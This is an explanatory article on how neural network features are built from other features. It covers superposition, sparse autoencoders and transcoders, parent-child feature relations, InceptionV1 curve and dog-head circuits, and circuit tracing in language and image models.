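# Features built on other features: hierarchical composition in neural network representations

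## What it means for one feature to be built on another

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, which it then turns into an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for. The usual answer is that the network represents *features*, which are properties of the input such as "contains a curved edge", "is about tennis" or "is in French". Many of these properties are related. For example, a detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for snouts and fur, anything about tennis is also about sport, and a blue square is both blue and square. Researchers use words like "hierarchy" and "composition" for all of these cases, although the cases differ and call for different tests.

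The practical questions about a trained network are what its features consist of and whether anyone can list them all.

### Layers, activations and directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a language model processing the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The model is a stack of *layers*, each of which performs a calculation on the output of the layers before it. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token (a word or word fragment). These numbers are its *activations*.

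In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer does not overwrite earlier work. It adds its result to a running total called the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention step in layer $k$, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that transforms the information at one token. Layer 20 can use whatever layer 5 adds, unless a layer in between cancels it. So two features can be present in the stream at the same time even if the network computed them many layers apart.

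A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space. The further the activations extend along the tennis direction, the more strongly the model represents the headline as being about tennis. The whole state is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, such as those for tennis, Djokovic, championship matches and events in England. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns only the last step, from features to activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails in some settings, since networks also encode some things in curved or multi-dimensional structures.

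A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are *nearly* at right angles. A network uses *superposition* when it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so when tennis is active, every direction that overlaps with the tennis direction looks slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. It is still a hypothesis that large language models also use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons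 respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen for other reasons.

Researchers often use two tools to study features. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a property chosen in advance, such as whether a headline is about tennis. *Ablation* means switching a feature off and measuring what changes downstream. For example, researchers can remove the tennis direction and check whether the model still predicts a word like "racket".

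### Finding features that nobody has named

To use a probe, someone has to think of the property first. Looking at single neurons avoids this, but a neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get round both problems. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. In its standard form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

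$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z + b$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one *latent*, the SAE's candidate for a feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's *decoder vector*, a column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The loss, averaged over a large body of text, has one term for reconstruction error and one for the total activation of the latents.

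Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but that number changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. They penalize the sum of activations instead. They usually also fix every decoder vector at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the vectors. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

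Two settings shape the latents that training produces. *Dictionary size* is the number of latents, and *L0* is the average number active on one input. Peng and colleagues compare them to the size of a vocabulary and the number of words one may use to describe a scene. Their experiments used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A larger dictionary leaves room for rarer and more specific latents. Ordinary training imposes no hierarchy on the latents, whatever the settings, and nothing guarantees that one latent matches one feature. A latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead (absorption).

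### Dependency, parenthood and combination

*Dependency* means that the network computes one feature from others in earlier layers. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a dog-head detector built from features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector built from features for wheels and windows. Each neuron in that network computes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer and sets negative totals to zero. A snout therefore raises the dog-head activation if the weight connecting them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Evidence for a dependency comes from these weights, or from how later features change when an earlier one is ablated.

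*Parent and child* is a fact about meaning, with consequences for when features are active. The parent is the more general feature, the child falls within its scope, and the child's presence implies the parent's. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, count strict "is a" relations here (tennis is a sport) as well as looser ones (a tennis racket is a specific aspect of tennis). The usual measure is *activation coverage*, which Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, define as

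$$\mathrm{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs where } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of inputs where } c \text{ is active}}$$

Suppose a racket latent fires on 1,000 images and a tennis latent fires on 930 of those, for a coverage of 0.93. If the tennis latent fires on 20,000 images in total, coverage in the opposite direction is below 0.05. This asymmetry indicates that the tennis latent is the parent.

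A *combination* is a latent that represents several independent features at once, such as "blue square". Peng and colleagues use an analogy to explain why one might arise. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and is allowed only a tiny vocabulary, could coin the word "sidewalktree". The word takes up one entry instead of two and shortens every description of the view, but it doesn't work for a tree without a sidewalk.

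Activation coverage does not distinguish a combination of features from a child feature. Blue and square are both present whenever "blue square" is active, so it would pass as a child of both. The distinction depends on whether what remains after removing the parent can occur without it. Removing blue from "blue square" leaves square, which also occurs without blue. But whatever distinguishes chickens from other birds occurs only in birds, so "chicken" is a child of bird. Some concepts are harder to classify. Grandien and colleagues remark that one can be sure of seeing a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash, so "tennis racket" could reasonably be called either a combination or a child.

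A feature can also depend on another without being a kind of it, as a dog head depends on a snout detector but is not a kind of snout. Conversely, a parent and its child can share a layer while the network computes neither from the other. The clearest case is word2vec, which has no layers to compute with and assigns each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations, also tend to occur together. They proved, for an idealised tree of words, that this alone makes the main axes of variation follow the taxonomy from coarse to fine. In their example, one axis separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers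 from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B model uses to score candidate next words. Owl lies within bird and bird within animal, although no step derives any of them from another.

The vectors inside a network's layers show a similar pattern, but it proves less. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the vectors of parents and children such as mammal and dog. Their average cosine similarity, a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1, is about 0.72, and the difference between child and parent is roughly at right angles to the parent. If the right angle were exact, mammal would account for about half of the squared length of the dog vector. The pattern holds at every layer, so parent and child are present in the same layers. This is consistent with the network working out "dog"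 from "mammal", "mammal" from "dog", or each separately from the tokens, and only examining the computation can show which.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

How a network stores composite things affects which features there are to find. Olah (2023) illustrates this in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, with an example from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible items, and each neuron is either on or off.

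A *local* code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. A *compositional* code, which Thorpe called semi-local, has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on two neurons. A *dense* code gives each item its own on-off pattern across four neurons, which allow sixteen patterns. The numbers of neurons the three codes need diverge quickly as more colours and shapes are added.

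| Code | Neurons, 4 colours × 4 shapes | Neurons on for one item | Neurons, 100 colours × 100 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 200 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 14 |

The local code is more flexible, though it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. The compositional code would activate red, blue, circle and square, which is also its pattern for a blue circle and a red square. A later neuron connected to the local code can also fire for black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum over the compositional code can do this. The weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the neuron's threshold, as would the weights for white and triangle, while black plus triangle and white plus circle would each have to stay at or below it. These conditions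 can't all hold, because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

The compositional code also needs only one new neuron for a fifth colour, instead of four, and once a later neuron uses "green", the same connection works for every green shape. The dense code needs the fewest neurons but is the hardest to use. Unless its patterns happen to follow some orderly scheme, most colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of its four neurons.

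Olah argues that these codes vary in two separate ways, rather than along a single scale from least to most distributed. The compositional code represents an item with several independent features, which is *composition*. The dense code again uses the sixteen colour-shape pairs as its features but packs them into fewer than sixteen neurons, which is *superposition*.

The two draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network needs a distinct pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If only one item ever occurs at a time, each item needs only one pattern, and the same neurons can represent $2^m$ items, though recovering them takes a nonlinear step. For example, four neurons can represent either four freely combining features or sixteen mutually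 exclusive items.

Most real features fall between these extremes because they are *sparse*. Few headlines mention Djokovic, and even fewer mention him together with algebraic geometry and tree frogs. Combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other uses. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, which is enough for 20 features if any combination may occur, 184 if at most three are active together, and 1,447 if at most two are. These figures are upper limits based only on counting patterns, and they ignore how hard the code is to read.

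*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that includes how the features are read out. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the decoder is wrong on one input in ten thousand. The best linear decoder recovers only half of the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

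### What a probe can and cannot find

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for "red" on the local code. The probe can be right every time by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, but the code's sixteen features are all for pairs, and "red" is a sum that the researcher supplied. Olah offers this as a caution about probing in general. It matters for hierarchy because successful probes for "red", "square" and "red square" are equally compatible with quite different internal arrangements.

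Ablation helps only to a limited extent. Removing the probe's direction from the local code makes the four red neurons sum to zero, but when a red square is present, the red-square neuron drops only from 1 to 0.75. This would hardly affect a later neuron that depends on red squares alone, but it would stop a later neuron that adds up all four from responding. The neuron that adds them up would itself be a genuine red feature one layer up, a parent that the network computes from its children.

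A probe can also score well just by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives words random labels. If a probe does just as well on those, its score is little evidence about the network. The same paper stresses that a network need not use what a probe can decode. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes, the information may be present in a form that no linear readout recovers. The two features sharing one number are an example.

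Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on six levels:

1. The activations carry some information about it.
2. A stated kind of decoder can recover its value.
3. Researchers have found the feature's own direction.
4. The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activations.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account correctly predicts the results of interventions it did not draw on.

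A good probe score reaches the second level. Claims about what a feature consists of need at least the third level, and claims that one feature depends on another need the fifth.

Elhage and colleagues want a list of every feature because it would support claims of the form "this network has nothing that does X", where X is a behaviour such as deliberate deception that no finite set of tests can rule out. The list is manageable for a compositional code, because its length grows with the number of colours plus the number of shapes, but for a code of pairs it grows with their product, and with every further property that the network binds in. If there are atomic features, ones that nobody can usefully write as sums of others, a list of those might be enough. But an SAE could reconstruct single coloured shapes perfectly with either eight latents or sixteen, so we can't tell from a good reconstruction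 which list the network uses.

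## Reading a feature's parts from the weights of an image network

The most direct way to learn what a feature depends on is to read the weights that lead into it. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues did this for parts of InceptionV1, a 2014 image network whose categories include about a hundred kinds of dog. They used no dictionaries and treated a single neuron as a feature wherever it seemed to have one meaning.

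Olah's slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divide the work into two steps, first understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. First-layer weights connect neurons to pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons, so researchers can interpret them only after learning what the neurons at both ends respond to. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights between them.

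InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network, which means that each neuron has a copy at every position in the image and all the copies share the same weights. The weights from one neuron to a neuron in the next layer therefore form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. With a 5×5 grid, the later neuron's activation at position $(x, y)$ is

$$a(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{n}\sum_{i=-2}^{2}\sum_{j=-2}^{2} W_n[i,j]\; a_n(x+i,\, y+j)\Big)$$

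Here $n$ runs over the neurons in the earlier layer and $b$ is a constant. A positive $W_n[i,j]$ excites the later neuron when neuron $n$ fires at offset $[i,j]$, and a negative one inhibits it. The formula is slightly simplified, because many of these neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate step. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of that step together, which ignores one point where the network sets negative values to zero.

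### The curve detector

Ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. Most of their input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a.

When an early curve detector and a full one later in the network have the same orientation, the strong positive weights in the 5×5 grid of weights connecting them form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Any short piece of a large arc is itself a gentle curve pointing in roughly the same direction, so the later neuron fires when early detectors respond to such pieces all along the arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the orientations match better.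 The whole pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation, so anyone who understands one of the ten detectors more or less understands the others.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that the early detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the full detectors do not. The inhibition helps to explain this difference. Suppose one early detector responds with 1 to its preferred curve and 0.2 to the reverse, and a second responds with 0.2 to the first curve and 1 to the reverse. A later neuron with a weight of +1 from the first detector and −1 from the second gets 0.8 for the first curve and −0.8 for the reverse. The network sets the negative value to zero, so the later neuron does not respond to the reversed curve.

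The weights can be read in the same way back to the pixels. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, simple edge filters feed detectors for short line segments, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which in turn feed the full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. These neurons are harder to label. One looked like a detector for upward curves with some odd secondary responses, until *Curve Detectors* showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

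### Checking the reading

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, only the last three of which are based on circuits. They recommend the same checks for other features.

| Argument | Finding for the curve detectors | Rests on circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusting an image to make the neuron fire reliably produces curves | No |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation | No |
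| Synthetic examples | It responds to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | No |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector fades and the next begins to fire | No |
| Implementation | The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | Yes |
| Use | Later neurons that draw on it respond to shapes that contain curves | Yes |
| Rebuilding | Weights set by hand produce a detector that behaves much like the original | Yes |

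The first four arguments are about what the neuron responds to, and their results would be the same whatever it was computed from. They still matter for judging whether one feature depends on another, because if either of two connected neurons is mislabeled, the interpretation of the weights between them will also be wrong.

*Curve Detectors* tested the label on one neuron in detail. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the patch nearly always contained a curve. But the neuron fires on only 11% of patches, and usually weakly, and he often had not labelled the patches that produced weak activations as curves. When each level of activation is weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output. The authors attribute the remainder to labelling errors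 and noise. Tracing the activation back to the previous layer gave this some support, because it revealed faint curves in many of the patches he had passed over. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is a good summary of the neuron's behaviour, but it does not hold for every input.

Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand tests whether the account of their weights is right. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. According to Shah, the author who set the weights did not look at the original network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of detectors on synthetic curves and reports that the artificial ones "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii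 and orientations. Shah adds that the rebuilt detectors could not handle varied colours and textures as the originals can. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI* that inserting the hand-coded neurons into the network mostly recovered its original performance. He lists as an open problem how much of that performance a better version could recover, for example one that handles colour.

The account of the weights is good enough to build a working curve detector, but it is incomplete. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and these may provide the missing robustness.

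### Dog heads, and the case for texture

InceptionV1's dog-head circuit spans four layers. For three layers, separate neurons detect heads facing left and heads facing right, forming two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. The network then combines these pathways in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". They found it surprising because the network could have used a cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some more direct connections bypass the two pathways.

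This circuit includes two of the relations between features. The general dog-head feature depends on features for snouts and fur, which are parts of a dog's head. It also depends on features for left-facing and right-facing heads, which are its children because they represent kinds of dog head. The weights show directly that the network computes this parent from its children.

These weights also depend on position. A neuron for "head with neck" takes input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. This bears on a dispute about whether such neurons detect objects. Olah and colleagues describe a sceptical literature, which in Olah's slides includes Geirhos and colleagues (2018) and Ilyas and colleagues (2019). This literature suggests that image networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot see, and that researchers may have misread the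 neurons that look meaningful. A supposed dog-head neuron might be a snout detector that responds over a wide area, or a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads, and photographs of dogs would activate all three.

The circuits work includes several pieces of evidence against this objection. Feature visualization for one such neuron produces a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which a detector for fur alone would not need. The weights for "head with neck" also depend on position in a way that a texture detector's weights need not. The strongest evidence is an experiment Olah reports, in which the network misclassified animals facing right after the detector for right-facing heads with necks was removed, so the network was using that feature to classify them.

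This answers the claim that image networks contain nothing but texture detectors. It does not settle how much they rely on texture overall, since a network can have a working head detector and still classify most images by fur. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Most of the neurons they did not understand must then have been in the later layers, where the dispute about objects and textures lies. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and Olah notes that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn meaningful features.

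### Cars stored in dog neurons

A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than dedicating another neuron to cars. This is called superposition, and it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

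Weights are hard to interpret when neurons respond to more than one feature. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations between features, which can't be considered separately. Suppose neuron A responds to cars and snouts, and neuron B to cars and floppy ears. A later neuron with a weight of +1 from each could detect cars, dogs or both. If the weights are +1 and −1, the car contributions cancel, so the later neuron doesn't respond to cars even though both of its inputs do.

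In principle, one can read the connection between two directions instead of two neurons. If $u$ is the direction of the earlier feature, $v$ the direction of the later one, and $W_{ij}$ the weight from earlier neuron $i$ to later neuron $j$, the connection is

$$w_{u \to v} = u^\top W v = \sum_i \sum_j u_i\, W_{ij}\, v_j$$

If each feature occupies a single neuron, the formula gives the ordinary weight between the two neurons. Otherwise, researchers need to know the features' directions to use it. The formula also omits the step in which each later neuron replaces a negative total with zero. If the later feature is spread over many neurons, the sum can therefore be wrong for any input that leaves some of them at zero.

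Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply candidate directions. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers of the same network. *Curve Detectors* had already described gaps in the orientations covered by the ten curve neurons, as well as "double curve" neurons that respond to two very different orientations and partly fill those gaps. Gorton found latents for several of the missing orientations, so the network has more curve features than those ten neurons. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve latents and a leftover double-curve latent. In further SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties, the leftover became weaker and the two ordinary latents stronger, so the leftover was probably a failure of the SAE and not a real feature.

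Another neuron, which detected boundaries with fur on one side, split into a latent for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries in the same orientation. These look like a parent and child, although Gorton did not measure their activation coverage. Gorton presents all of these as examples, not as a systematic survey. Gorton also studied each layer separately, and so did not read the weights between latents.

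### Dictionaries for vision transformers and image generators

A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce a network component's output from its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations. An SAE latent's effect on later features is hard to trace because the latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own cut-off at zero. A transcoder helps by replacing the component's whole computation with latents that have explicit inputs and outputs.

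Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied a version of this to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its image half is a transformer that cuts each picture into patches and treats every patch as a token, with one extra token that gathers a summary of the whole image. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, the latents of each layer help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

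$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}$$

Here $z_i$ denotes the latent activations at layer $i$, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $j$. The researchers then ran CLIP with these reconstructions in place of its own MLP outputs. The accuracies below are for one of their models on 100 ImageNet categories.

| MLPs replaced | Accuracy, summary token only | Accuracy, all tokens |
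|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 layers | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 layers | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 layers | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

When the transcoder handles only the summary token and the original MLPs still process all the patches, the results look excellent. When the transcoder also handles the patches in the early layers, errors build up and accuracy falls by more than 11 points. If vision transformers assemble edges and curves in their early layers, as InceptionV1 does, the replacement is least reliable where those circuits would be. In a second model, which uses smaller patches, accuracy fell less, from 84.3% to 83.1% with the best of three kinds of transcoder.

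Chatzoudis and colleagues also scored how much each earlier layer contributes to a later one. For patches, most of the contribution comes from the same layer, while the summary token draws on layers throughout the network. They tested the scores on the final layer's output. On the ImageNet categories, removing the top-scoring layer's contribution cut accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, the two conditions gave nearly the same accuracy (59.7% and 60.0%), which supports the scores much less. Because the scores are for whole layers, they don't show which latents form a car or a dog head, and Chatzoudis and colleagues leave tracing concepts to future work.

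Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did trace individual latents, in the image generator FLUX.1. The version they used turns random noise into a picture in four steps, and many of its layers process text tokens and image tokens in separate streams that exchange information through attention. They trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of these layers. If one holds the attention pattern fixed at its value for a particular input, the contribution of an earlier latent $s$ to the total input of a later latent $t$ is simply

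$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the earlier latent. The "virtual weight" $w_{s \to t}$ plays the part of the 5×5 grids in InceptionV1, but it is valid only for one prompt and one step, because the attention pattern changes with the input. Mazur and colleagues combined these contributions into attribution graphs, which map how features drove later features on one input.

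Some of the findings resemble the older circuits. A text latent that fires on the word "dog" has negative connections to cat features, much as opposed curve detectors inhibit each other. Inverting this latent never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing only the dog features did so once. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of attempts. The combined test also used different intervention strengths, so it doesn't isolate the latent's effect, but it suggests that the inhibition is real.

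The graph for a baseball bat contained latents that fire on the words "baseball bat" and others that fire on related words, such as "batter" and "glove", but not on "baseball bat". Suppressing the related-word latents left a plain wooden stick, with the bat's shape but not its identity, in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the "baseball bat" latents had that effect in only 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object. A search for latents active on "baseball bat" would have missed the related-word latents.

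Mazur and colleagues also tested whether using graphs to choose which latents to suppress works better than simpler methods. FLUX.1 tends to draw a "white stop sign" in red, because latents active on "stop sign" raise the red feature more than "white" lowers it. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the red feature and three latents chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Choosing the three latents most often active together with the red feature instead gave 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The object was destroyed in 13.8% of images with the graph-based choice and 21.7% with the co-activation choice. A single annotator judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The search for circuits was exploratory and covered about 2,000 latents and 150 graphs.

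The graphs also leave much unexplained. For an image feature, the latents in a pruned graph account for 46% of the total. Another 30% comes from error terms, which combine what the transcoders fail to reconstruct with contributions from latents that the search did not trace further back. The rest comes from the raw input or is lost in pruning. For text features, the latents account for 84%.

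## Tracing how features depend on each other in a language model

Researchers cannot read a feature's parts from the weights of a transformer as they did in InceptionV1. Superposition is an obstacle in both, and transformers add two more. Each layer takes the whole residual stream as input, including the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 even though no weight matrix connects them directly. The strength of a connection also depends on the prompt, because the model recalculates how much information attention moves between tokens for each input.

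### Measuring effects with sparse autoencoders

One way around these obstacles is to change a feature and measure the effects. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention step and MLP, and on the residual stream at every layer, then treated the latents as parts of the model. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so they kept the remaining error as an extra part, called an *error node*.

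To find the latents behind subject-verb agreement, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a latent is the change in $m$ on the first prompt when the latent takes the value it has on the second. Running the model again for each latent would take too long, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

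$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}})$$

If a latent's activation is 2 for "The teacher" and 0 for "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is +0.8, a shift towards "are". Marks and colleagues made the estimate more accurate by taking the gradient at ten points between the two values. They kept the latents and error nodes with the largest effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

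They scored each circuit $C$ by its *faithfulness*. This is the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit stays at its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. A circuit of latents needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The scores were also computed with the earliest layers left intact, because those layers mostly handle specific words.

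The circuit that the researchers interpreted by hand did much worse than the headline figure. It covered sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. Its latents have sensible roles. They detect whether the subject is singular or plural, detect the end of the relative clause, carry the subject's number to that point, and promote the matching verb form.

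Latents chosen in this way can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the classifier's circuit and switched off the latents that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

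### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

The connections in a sparse feature circuit are approximations, because an SAE latent affects later latents partly through the MLPs in between. Transcoders, which the studies of CLIP and FLUX.1 also used, avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders at the AI company Anthropic. They did so for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latent activations are

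$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As in the CLIP study, each latent helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. An ordinary, per-layer transcoder reconstructs only its own layer's output. If $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is its reconstruction, training minimizes

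$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so the second term comes closer to counting active latents than a plain sum of activations does. Multiplying by each decoder vector's length serves the same purpose as fixing that length at one in an SAE.

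The cross-layer design shortens the chains. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in layer 1. Merging makes the result easier to follow but can hide real steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer version omits this interaction.

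### Calculating an edge

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model. They substitute the transcoder for the MLPs and add the reconstruction errors back in as constants. They also hold two more things at the values they had in the original run, namely the attention patterns and the denominators with which the model rescales its residual stream. Everything between one latent's output and another's input is then linear, and an edge has an exact value:

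$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

The source latent $s$, with activation $a_s$, writes its decoder vectors into several layers. The matrix $J$ sums over every path from the source to the target's layer and token. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through an attention head transforms it and multiplies it by the head's attention weight. Latent $t$ responds only to the part of the result that lies along its encoder vector $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$.

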